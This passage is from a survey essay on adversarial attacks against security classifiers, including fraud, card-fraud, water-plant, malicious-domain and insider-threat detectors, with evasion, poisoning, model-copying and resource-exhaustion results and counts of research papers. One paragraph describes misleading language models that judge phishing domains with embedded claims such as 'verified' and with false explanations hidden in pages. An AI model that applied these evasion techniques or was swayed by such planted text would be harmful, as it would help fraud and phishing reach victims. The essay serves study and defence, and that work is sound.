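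### Missed frauds as training data

An undetected fraud can also poison the detector. When the bank retrains it, the missed transfer is labeled legitimate, so the detector becomes less likely to flag similar ones. The fraudster can then steal larger amounts. The wrong label comes from the detector's own mistake, whereas the attacks on spam filters and malware detectors described earlier used correctly labeled data.

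*Fraud Detection Under Siege*, by Paladini, Monti and colleagues, simulated attacks on bank fraud detectors using two sets of real bank transfers with artificial frauds added. Fraudsters with limited or no knowledge of the detector were caught 55% to 91% of the time. But the attacks could last up to a couple of months, and the average amount stolen ranged from €41,995 to €388,342 across settings. A real attack might end sooner, because a customer who notices missing money will complain, and the bank can then correct the labels on the fraudulent transfers.

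As a defence, Paladini and colleagues altered genuine transfers to resemble disguised fraud and retrained the detector on those it had missed. Against fraudsters with limited knowledge, this usually cut the amount stolen by 32% to 96%, and sometimes stopped the attack. One detector, which also learned from analysts' feedback, improved less and sometimes got worse. The defence also increased false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. Standard adversarial training, which adds noise to the features, brought no significant improvement, probably because real disguised transfers don't look like noisy versions of known frauds.

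### Stolen cards

Someone who buys a stolen card number usually can't see the cardholder's past payments. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, argue that this makes most earlier attacks unrealistic for card fraud. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports that card-fraud models are vulnerable to transfer attacks, but to train the surrogate model for such an attack, a fraudster would need labelled payment data, which is hard to get.

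A card fraudster also can't test a payment without attempting it. In Lunghi and colleagues' model, each attempt either succeeds or gets the card blocked, so the fraudster has to learn what works while losing as few cards as possible. But the payment doesn't have to look normal to a person, since investigators examine only the few payments the system flags.

Their attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that bring a reward. For each card, the program chooses values for the features it controls, such as the amount, and receives a reward of 1 if the payment goes through. The researchers compared this attack with a simpler one that imitates a sample of genuine payments. The table shows success rates on artificial data when the fraudster knew neither the card's history nor the shop's.

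| Detector | Imitation | Learning, first 300 attempts | Learning, all 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 26% | 24% | 28% |
| Neural network | 33% | 80% | 97% |

Carminati and colleagues' random forest detected attacks far more often than their neural network did. Over the first 300 attempts, the fraudster would have lost about 228 cards against the random forest, compared with 60 against the neural network. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this difference, because the two detectors missed similar shares of ordinary fraud, 18% and 19%.

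On real card payments from 2013, the learning attack did better against random forests, reaching 64% over 4,000 attempts in the hardest setting. However, the features in that dataset are anonymized, so the researchers had to choose at random which ones the fraudster could control. They also made half the payments in every dataset fraudulent. Carminati and colleagues put the usual share of fraud in banking data at 0.1% to 1%, so a working detector would need a much lower false positive rate and might behave differently.

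### Industrial control

In a water plant, sensors measure levels and flows, and small computers called controllers use the readings to operate pumps and valves. An anomaly detector learns how the readings normally change together. For example, if a pump adds 120 litres to a tank with a base of one square metre, the level should rise by 12 centimetres. The detector predicts the readings, or rebuilds them as Kitsune does with flow records, and raises an alarm if the result differs too much from the actual readings.

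To attack an industrial control system, an adversary first needs access to the plant's network. They can then send false readings or commands, but the physical damage they want to cause shows up in many sensors at once.

Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, tested whether an attacker with full knowledge of the detector could do damage without raising an alarm. They used recorded attacks on SWaT, a small working water treatment plant built for research in Singapore. In one attack, a false reading makes a tank seem fuller than it is, so the plant drains it too far. When the detector modelled only that sensor, they found a false reading that raised no alarm and should still have drained the tank. When they added one more feature to the model, the reading that avoided detection no longer caused the damage. When they also allowed only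 small changes to the readings, the attacks failed in every experiment.

Kravchik and Shabtai conclude that the laws of physics make attack detectors for industrial control systems more trustworthy than image classifiers. But they tested only the recorded attacks and relied on the model to estimate how the plant would respond.

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, found much weaker protection, probably mainly because their attacker damages the process separately and alters only the detector's copy of the readings. Hiding the damage therefore doesn't undo it, whereas Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker had to mislead the controller and the detector with the same reading. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) also describes an attack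 that treats the two separately, sending one false value to the controller and another to the detector.

The table shows the share of attack readings that Erba and colleagues' detector caught. When the attacker hid nothing, the detector caught 68% on a real water distribution testbed and 60% on a simulated one. In a replay, the attacker sends old, normal readings. In the white-box attack, the attacker searches for readings that the detector accepts. In the black-box attack, the attacker uses a neural network, trained on intercepted normal readings, to make abnormal readings look normal.

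| Readings the attacker controls | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real testbed, all 82 sensors | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| Real testbed, one controller's sensors | 64% | 12% | 36% |
| Simulation, all 43 sensors | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| Simulation, one controller's sensors | 36% | 34% | 34% |

An attacker who controls every sensor doesn't need machine learning, because replaying old readings works at least as well. On the real testbed, replaying the readings from one controller's sensors barely helped, because they no longer matched the current readings elsewhere. The computed attacks kept the readings consistent. Erba and colleagues also tried the computed attacks live on the testbed. The detector had caught four of five manipulations without concealment, but it caught none when the attack concealed them. In that test, the attacker controlled all the sensors, and the researchers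 simulated the interception of the readings.

Physical constraints therefore limit an attacker who must use the same false reading for both purposes, but they give much less protection if the attacker can alter the channel that carries data to the detector. Authenticating the sensor signals would address that weakness directly, though Erba and colleagues note that it would add overhead to normal operation.

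In industrial control, poisoning has been studied less than evasion. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, cite three earlier studies of evasion and two of poisoning, and *Attack Pattern Mining* describes six of evasion. The lists may overlap, so the total is probably around ten. Ozbek and colleagues mixed recorded attacks into the supposedly normal training data of 11 detectors, in amounts of 1% to 10%. Detectors that compare each reading with its nearest neighbours were affected most, because a later attack can closely match a recorded one in the training data.

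PCA was among the more stable methods in Ozbek and colleagues' tests, although attackers had easily poisoned Rubinstein and colleagues' PCA network detector. Those attackers designed their traffic to mislead PCA, while Ozbek and colleagues chose attack records at random or by their similarity to normal data. Their results are therefore a better guide to the effects of careless data handling than to those of a skilled attack.

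### Attacks that unfold over several decisions

The plant experiments disguise attacks that somebody had already planned. A patient attacker could instead choose each step according to how the system has responded so far. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe such an attacker mathematically. The system moves between states, and in each state the attacker tries to trigger a particular action. If the attempt succeeds with probability α, then:

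chance of reaching the chosen state = α + (1 − α) × the chance of reaching it without an attack

With α = 0.3 and a normal chance of 0.2, the result is 0.44. The attacker repeats this calculation over all possible sequences of states to find the best action in each one. In Choi and colleagues' example, an attacker who wants a self-driving car to stop might first push it towards parking, if the models it uses while parking are easier to fool than those it uses while braking.

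Testing each classifier separately can therefore miss the most useful attack, because the best first step depends on weaknesses in later states. The paper, dated November 2026, describes work in progress. It measures no real attacks, and its example is not an industrial plant.

### Machine-generated domain names

Malware often has to contact its operator for instructions. Defenders could block a single fixed domain name, so some malware computes a long list of new names every day. The operator runs the same program, registers one of the names and waits for the infected computers to find it. A classifier can flag the generated names by their spelling, since many look like random letters.

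The malware's author can freely change the rule that generates domain names, as long as the names are valid and unregistered and every infected computer generates the same ones. Unlike a bank transfer, a domain name has no history, and it doesn't need to appeal to people.

A neural classifier of domain names turns each character into a list of numbers. A gradient attack can change those numbers slightly, but the result no longer corresponds to any character, and rounding it to the nearest real one may undo the attack. Other attacks replace whole characters. *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (2024) reports that training on both altered numbers and altered names worked best. Averaged over the white-box attacks that produced real names, the miss rate was about 10% lower than after training on altered numbers alone, and 3.6% lower than after training on altered names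 alone.

The strongest attack still got 96% of its domain names past the jointly trained classifier, and several others reached 94% to 95%. The attackers had complete knowledge of the model, which a malware author might not have.

A classifier that misses 96% of generated names can still reveal an infected computer. Suppose the computer looks up 50 generated names in a day, and the classifier's errors are independent. The chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87%. But with a false positive rate of 1%, an uninfected computer that looks up 50 unfamiliar names also has a 39% chance of at least one flag, so defenders would need other evidence to tell the two apart.

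Language models can also judge domain names, including those of phishing sites. An attacker who owns a domain can try to influence that judgment by adding almost any words to the left of the domain. *ClaimMirage* (2026) examines how claims written into a name affect a model's judgment of it. For example, an attacker could put the word "verified" in a phishing site's address. Koide and colleagues similarly hid false explanations in phishing pages, which have room for far more text.

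### Insider threats

An insider-threat detector looks for employees who misuse their access, for example by copying customer records before leaving for a competitor. It reads logs of logins, opened files, emails and connected storage devices, and compares each person's activity with their own past activity or with that of colleagues in similar jobs.

The employee can't edit the logs without special access, but can choose how fast to work. Suppose someone normally opens 100 files a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and the detector raises an alarm above 160. By opening 150 a day, they could take 50 extra files daily, or 1,000 in a month of 20 working days, without setting it off. If the detector keeps updating its baseline, they could also raise their activity gradually, much as Rubinstein and colleagues' attackers did with network traffic. An employee who has already resigned may not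 have enough time to do this.

It is hard to establish how well this would work against real detectors. Companies have good reason to keep their logs private because the logs show what employees do, and a single company may have few confirmed cases to learn from. Researchers can use simulated employees instead, but a simulation contains only the habits its designers thought of. Dyrmishi and colleagues list access control as an application area but not insider threats, although their review covers only tabular data and many insider-threat detectors read sequences of events.

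### Why these systems are hard to test

Anyone can download EMBER's malware classifier or submit a file to VirusTotal, but banks' fraud detectors have no equivalent public access, and testing one without permission would mean attempting fraud. Carminati and colleagues could include a working system only because a bank cooperated, and they still had to invent the frauds. Paladini and colleagues say that privacy and the lack of public data hold back research on banking fraud. Plant operators have even more reason to refuse, since a failed experiment could damage equipment. Researchers therefore keep using the same few water testbeds, whose results may not apply to a power grid or a chemical plant.

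Altered features are also difficult to turn back into real payments or sensor readings. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* gives this kind of difficulty as a major reason researchers prefer to attack image classifiers. Domain names are an exception, because the classifier reads the name itself and anyone can generate new ones. For domain names, outsiders mainly lack access to the classifiers that companies actually use.

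Public code would let other researchers repeat an attack on their own data, but Dyrmishi and colleagues found it for only 21 of the 61 attacks they reviewed. A bank that wanted to test its detector against the others would have to rebuild most of them from their published descriptions.

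## How the research is spread and where little exists

Most adversarial research concerns images, even though spammers, fraudsters and malware authors have clearer motives to mislead a classifier than people who alter photographs. Researchers who have counted the papers agree that images dominate, but their figures for security research differ widely, mainly because they searched different sources.

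### Two counts

In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) collected published attacks to help companies estimate their risks. They searched Google Scholar with phrases that combined a type of attack with a field, such as poisoning with finance, and kept papers published since 2010 in a fixed list of conferences and journals. They then used a language model to write a separate record for every attack variant and every field each paper covered.

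Computer vision accounted for 56% of the publications and cybersecurity for 21%. Vision papers rose sharply from 2017 to a peak in 2021. In that period, they outnumbered cybersecurity papers by three to one and language papers by ten to one. Integrity attacks, which include evasion, made up over 80% of the records. Availability attacks made up 4% of the records overall, 7% in cybersecurity and 14% in networking.

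Shapira and colleagues checked 50 records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. Errors at that rate hardly affect the finding that vision is the largest field, but they could distort the small categories. For example, 40 out of 1,000 records would be availability attacks. If the language model had wrongly put 2% of the other records in that category, about 20 of those 40 would be errors.

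Apruzzese and colleagues counted papers by hand. They started with all 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 131 candidates. They excluded 43, including those on federated learning, in which many computers train one model together. Two researchers independently read each of the remaining 88.

Of these 88 papers, 63% used images and only about four (5%) covered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Seventy-eight covered only deep learning, although many security classifiers use decision trees or linear models. About half covered evasion, a fifth poisoning and a tenth model copying. Half released code, and a fifth included experiments on real systems.

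Only three papers gave a cost in money. Two estimated that an attacker's queries would cost a few dollars, and the third listed the prices of projectors for an attack that uses light. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, none of the three included the attacker's working time, which was the main resource used by the winners of the MLSEC phishing contest.

### How the method changes the figures

The choice of venues has a very large effect on how many papers a search finds. Verkerken and colleagues found 201 papers on attacks against intrusion detectors alone, while the four security conferences published about four papers in three years on malware, phishing and intrusion detection combined. Someone who read only those conferences would conclude that hardly anybody studies these attacks. The list of venues in *FRAME* is much longer, but it includes five computer vision conferences and none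 devoted to biometrics. Its 2010 starting date also excludes the early work on spam filters by Dalvi, Lowd, Nelson and their colleagues.

The figures also depend on how domains are defined. Shapira and colleagues treated networks, speech and finance as separate from cybersecurity, and an attack on face recognition could easily count as computer vision. Their 21% therefore probably understates the share of research on security classifiers if the term includes voice recognition and bank fraud detection.

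Some reviews exclude the attacks that real evaders are most likely to use. Dyrmishi and colleagues excluded random changes made without a formal method from their review of 53 studies of tabular data. Yet *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* treats such blind changes as the most practical threat to intrusion detectors.

There appears to be no count of papers by security domain for 2024 to 2026. The closest is in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026), which classifies the papers cited in 16 overviews of AI security and privacy. Zhang found 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Among papers from security venues, the ratio was 2.1 to 1. The number of papers falls after 2022, but Zhang attributes this to the time overviews take to cite new work.

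Even the division into attacks and defences depends on definitions. Zhang counts tools that protect people from face recognition as attacks because they defeat a classifier. Researchers who study website fingerprinting would call a similar tool for network traffic a defence.

### The gaps listed in 2021

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, the 2021 survey by Rosenberg and colleagues, listed kinds of research that existed for images but not for security. The table shows the current state of six of them.

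| Gap in 2021 | State in late 2026 | Deciding work |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | Filled for malware and faces | Severi and colleagues (2020) |
| Inputs that exhaust computing resources | Still thin | No known test on a security classifier |
| Copying a security model through queries | Partly filled | The Proofpoint case (2019) |
| Flaws in the learning software | Still thin | No known attack on a malware classifier |
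| Attacks carried through to real inputs | Partly filled | *DroidBreaker* (2026) for Android apps, Verkerken and colleagues (2026) for networks |
| Robustness measures for discrete data | Partly filled | *EXE-Bench* (2026) |

The first gap had already closed when the survey appeared, since Severi and colleagues had published their malware backdoors a year earlier. Rosenberg and colleagues' own table of biometric attacks also includes two face recognition backdoors. In one, from 2017, Xinyun Chen and colleagues added training photographs that showed a particular accessory. A person who later wore it in front of the camera would trigger the backdoor. The other used a square inserted into the digital image, which is harder to present to a camera.

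### Copying a model

In a model copying attack, the attacker sends inputs to a classifier, records its outputs and trains a new model on this data. The copy may be valuable in itself, or the attacker may use it to plan how to evade the original classifier.

If a linear classifier reveals exact scores, an attacker can calculate its weights directly. For example, if an empty message scores −1 and a message containing only "loan" scores 1.5, the weight of "loan" is 2.5. Each further word takes one more message. More complex models require far more queries, and the result is only an approximation.

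Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, describe three measures of success:

accuracy = the share of test inputs that the copy classifies correctly

fidelity = the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original agree

transferability = the share of adversarial examples made for the copy that also mislead the original

A copy can do well on one measure and worse on another. Suppose a malware detector and its copy each classify 90 of 100 files correctly but make their ten mistakes on different files. The copy's accuracy is 90%, but its fidelity is only 80%. A rival company might be satisfied with that copy, but a malware author would care more about transferability.

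Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them about image classifiers. The rest covered text, graphs, recommendation systems and self-driving cars, among other subjects, and were too scattered to support general conclusions. Even the image papers are hard to compare, because few stated explicitly what the attacker knew and could do.

Rosenberg and colleagues wrote that model-copying attacks had been carried out only on image models, but outsiders had copied Proofpoint's commercial spam filter by 2019. It remains unclear how well copying works on other security products. Many malware and fraud studies train surrogate models on separate data instead of the target's outputs, so they measure whether attacks transfer to the target without testing whether anyone could copy it. Oliynyk and colleagues left out papers that measured only transferability, so they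 may have missed some relevant security research.

Copying a detector can also be impractical. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the winners of the 2021 MLSEC contest planned to copy the phishing detectors. They dropped the plan because it required too many queries to beat the leading team, which had used only a few hundred.

### Inputs that exhaust a classifier

A sponge example is an input that makes a model use far more time or energy than usual. Rosenberg and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which such inputs needed 10 to 200 times the resources of ordinary ones. They expected similar attacks on security classifiers to follow, such as Windows programs that take a very long time to classify.

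Sponge examples exploit the shortcuts that make models efficient. Some systems skip calculations that involve zeros, so an input that activates more of the network's neurons leaves less to skip. In language models, the amount of computation depends on how many pieces the text breaks into and how long the answer is. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains that attackers can use a genetic algorithm to find inputs that require more computation, by repeatedly combining and altering the most demanding ones found so far.

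Attackers can also cause the slowdown by tampering with training. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) describes a poisoning attack that makes a model consume more energy on every input, almost cancelling the benefit of specialised hardware. The attacker needs to control only a few of the model's training updates, which could be possible if a company outsources its training.

Researchers have since extended these attacks to several kinds of system. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) cites work on phones, language models, systems that learn by trial and error, and object detectors, which slow down when an image produces too many candidate objects. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) attacks spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses. It measures the damage as:

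energy inflation = operations needed for the altered input ÷ operations needed for the original

The attacker in that paper tries to keep the answer and the time taken to reach it almost unchanged, so that the user notices nothing.

None of these studies attacks a spam filter, a malware detector or another security classifier. The 7% and 14% shares in *FRAME* don't show otherwise, because its availability category also includes poisoning that raises a model's error rate. A security version would be worth testing, since outsiders can send mail filters as many messages as they like. If a share p of inputs each takes k times the normal work, then:

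average work = (1 − p) + p × k

With p = 1% and k = 100, the average is 1.99, so one hostile message in a hundred would double the filter's workload.

The obvious defence is to stop processing an input once it reaches a fixed limit, but the operator of a security classifier must then decide what to do with the unfinished input. Letting it through gives attackers a way to evade the filter, and blocking it may stop legitimate mail.

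Operators may have good reason to worry less about availability attacks than about evasion. People who ran a malware classifier for email told Shapira and colleagues that they considered availability attacks less serious because a disruption would alert them quickly. That reasoning applies to a sudden overload, but less well to a gradual rise in the computing bill.

### Software flaws, real inputs and discrete data

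Learned classifiers run on ordinary software, which can contain bugs. Rosenberg and colleagues cite researchers who found vulnerabilities in popular machine learning libraries that could let an attacker crash a program, take control of it or change its output. One of the affected programs was Malheur, which groups malware by its behaviour, but Rosenberg and colleagues knew of no such attack on a malware classifier when they wrote their survey. Later examples may exist outside the literature on adversarial attacks, because a company that finds such a bug would probably fix and record it as a normal software vulnerability.

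Attackers can also target the steps that prepare a model's input. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on the program that resizes images for an object recogniser, in which the resized image shows something different from the original. The model labels the resized image correctly, so testing the model alone would miss the attack, even though the system gives the wrong label for the original.

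Progress on real inputs varies by domain. Scano and colleagues confirmed that most of their altered Android apps still worked, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* tests attacks on a detector in use. Research on intrusion detectors has progressed more slowly, and most of it still edits flow records. elShehaby and Matrawy note that one earlier study of whether intruders could use these attacks in practice also considered only changes to features.

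The sixth gap is how to measure the size of a change. For images, researchers usually limit how much each pixel may change, but this makes little sense for features that have no natural distance between values. Replacing a program's call to write a file with a call to read one is a single change, and so is replacing it with a call to edit the Windows registry, but neither is small in any useful sense. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan application in which "employed" becomes "unemployed". Only one value has changed, but the lender would now be right to refuse the loan.

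Ponte and colleagues' *EXE-Bench* partly fills this gap by counting changed bytes. The benchmark TabularBench discards altered rows that break the data's rules. But some bytes are harder to change than others, and a valid row may still take a lot of effort to produce. A better measure would add up the effort each change requires of the attacker, as Dalvi and colleagues' formula did in 2004. Researchers still have no agreed way to quantify that effort for programs or network traffic.

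### Coverage by domain

The table compares the domains using the studies and cases discussed so far. "Well studied" means many groups have run experiments, "some" means roughly three to ten studies, and "few" means one or two. A dash means none of the studies or cases discussed is an example, although others may exist.

| Domain | Evasion | Poisoning | Model copying | Resource exhaustion | Field evidence |
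|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters | Well studied | Few | One commercial filter | – | Several campaigns |
| Phishing-site detectors | Well studied | – | – | – | Mainly one company's data |
| Malware detectors | Well studied | Some | – | – | Isolated cases |
| Face recognition | Well studied | Some | – | – | Morphed passports |
| Fingerprints and irises | Some | – | – | – | – |
| Voice recognition | Well studied | – | – | – | – |
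| Typing, gait and body signals | Few for each | – | – | – | – |
| Encrypted traffic | Well studied for Tor | – | – | – | – |
| Intrusion detection | Well studied, mostly on features | Some | – | – | – |
| Fraud detection | Some | Few | – | – | – |
| Industrial control | Some | Some | – | – | – |
| Machine-generated domain names | Some | – | – | – | – |
| Insider threats | – | – | – | – | – |

A dash is not evidence of safety, since nobody has shown, for example, that fingerprint systems resist poisoning or that fraud detectors are hard to copy. A failed attack is only slightly better evidence, because the attack may have been weak, as it was in the first tests of non-linear PDF detectors. Stronger assurance requires a proof, such as the proof of a limit on how accurately any classifier can identify traffic protected by Tamaraw. Even a proof covers only the attacks it describes, as the gap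 in MalSets' guarantee shows.

Most domains lack field evidence of attacks, but criminals may still be attacking classifiers there. A bank that loses money to a disguised transfer has little reason to publish the details, and it may not know that the fraudster was trying to mislead a classifier.

### Why images dominate

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the focus on images mainly to the popularity of image recognition as a research subject and the difficulty of attacking anything else from start to finish. They note that changing a program can break it, that programs vary in length, and that a program's mix of features, unlike pixels, are not all equally easy to change.

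This explains why so many security studies stop at feature lists, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the whole imbalance. Text is also easy to edit, yet vision papers outnumbered language papers by ten to one around the peak. Part of that gap may exist because words are discrete, so standard gradient methods don't apply to them directly.

Open data seems at least as important as ease of alteration. About 80% of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues read used standard benchmarks, which let researchers start quickly and compare results. Within security, Windows programs are among the hardest objects to alter safely, yet the EMBER dataset made them a popular target, and one public collection of traces did the same for website fingerprinting. Spam is easier to alter than either, but researchers have studied it less.

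Much of the field evidence is missing because products are closed. Apruzzese and colleagues distinguish products that hide their code but return an answer from "invisible" systems, whose users may not know whether the system acted, when or why. Many bank and network detectors are invisible. Researchers without access tend to build their own model and may then assume that the attacker knows too much about it. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that research often assumes access that attackers rarely have, though every type of attack they examined was possible in at least some real settings.

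Zhang points out that companies have little incentive to publish how they protect their models, so the public literature may contain fewer defences than companies use. Academic incentives also favour attack papers, which need only one successful break, while reviewers expect a defence to withstand many attacks.

The effect of legal and ethical limits is harder to measure, because a count of published papers leaves out experiments that a lawyer or an ethics board stopped. Apruzzese and colleagues say that user privacy often prevents researchers from releasing real data, and that employers may forbid them to publish code that would help attackers.
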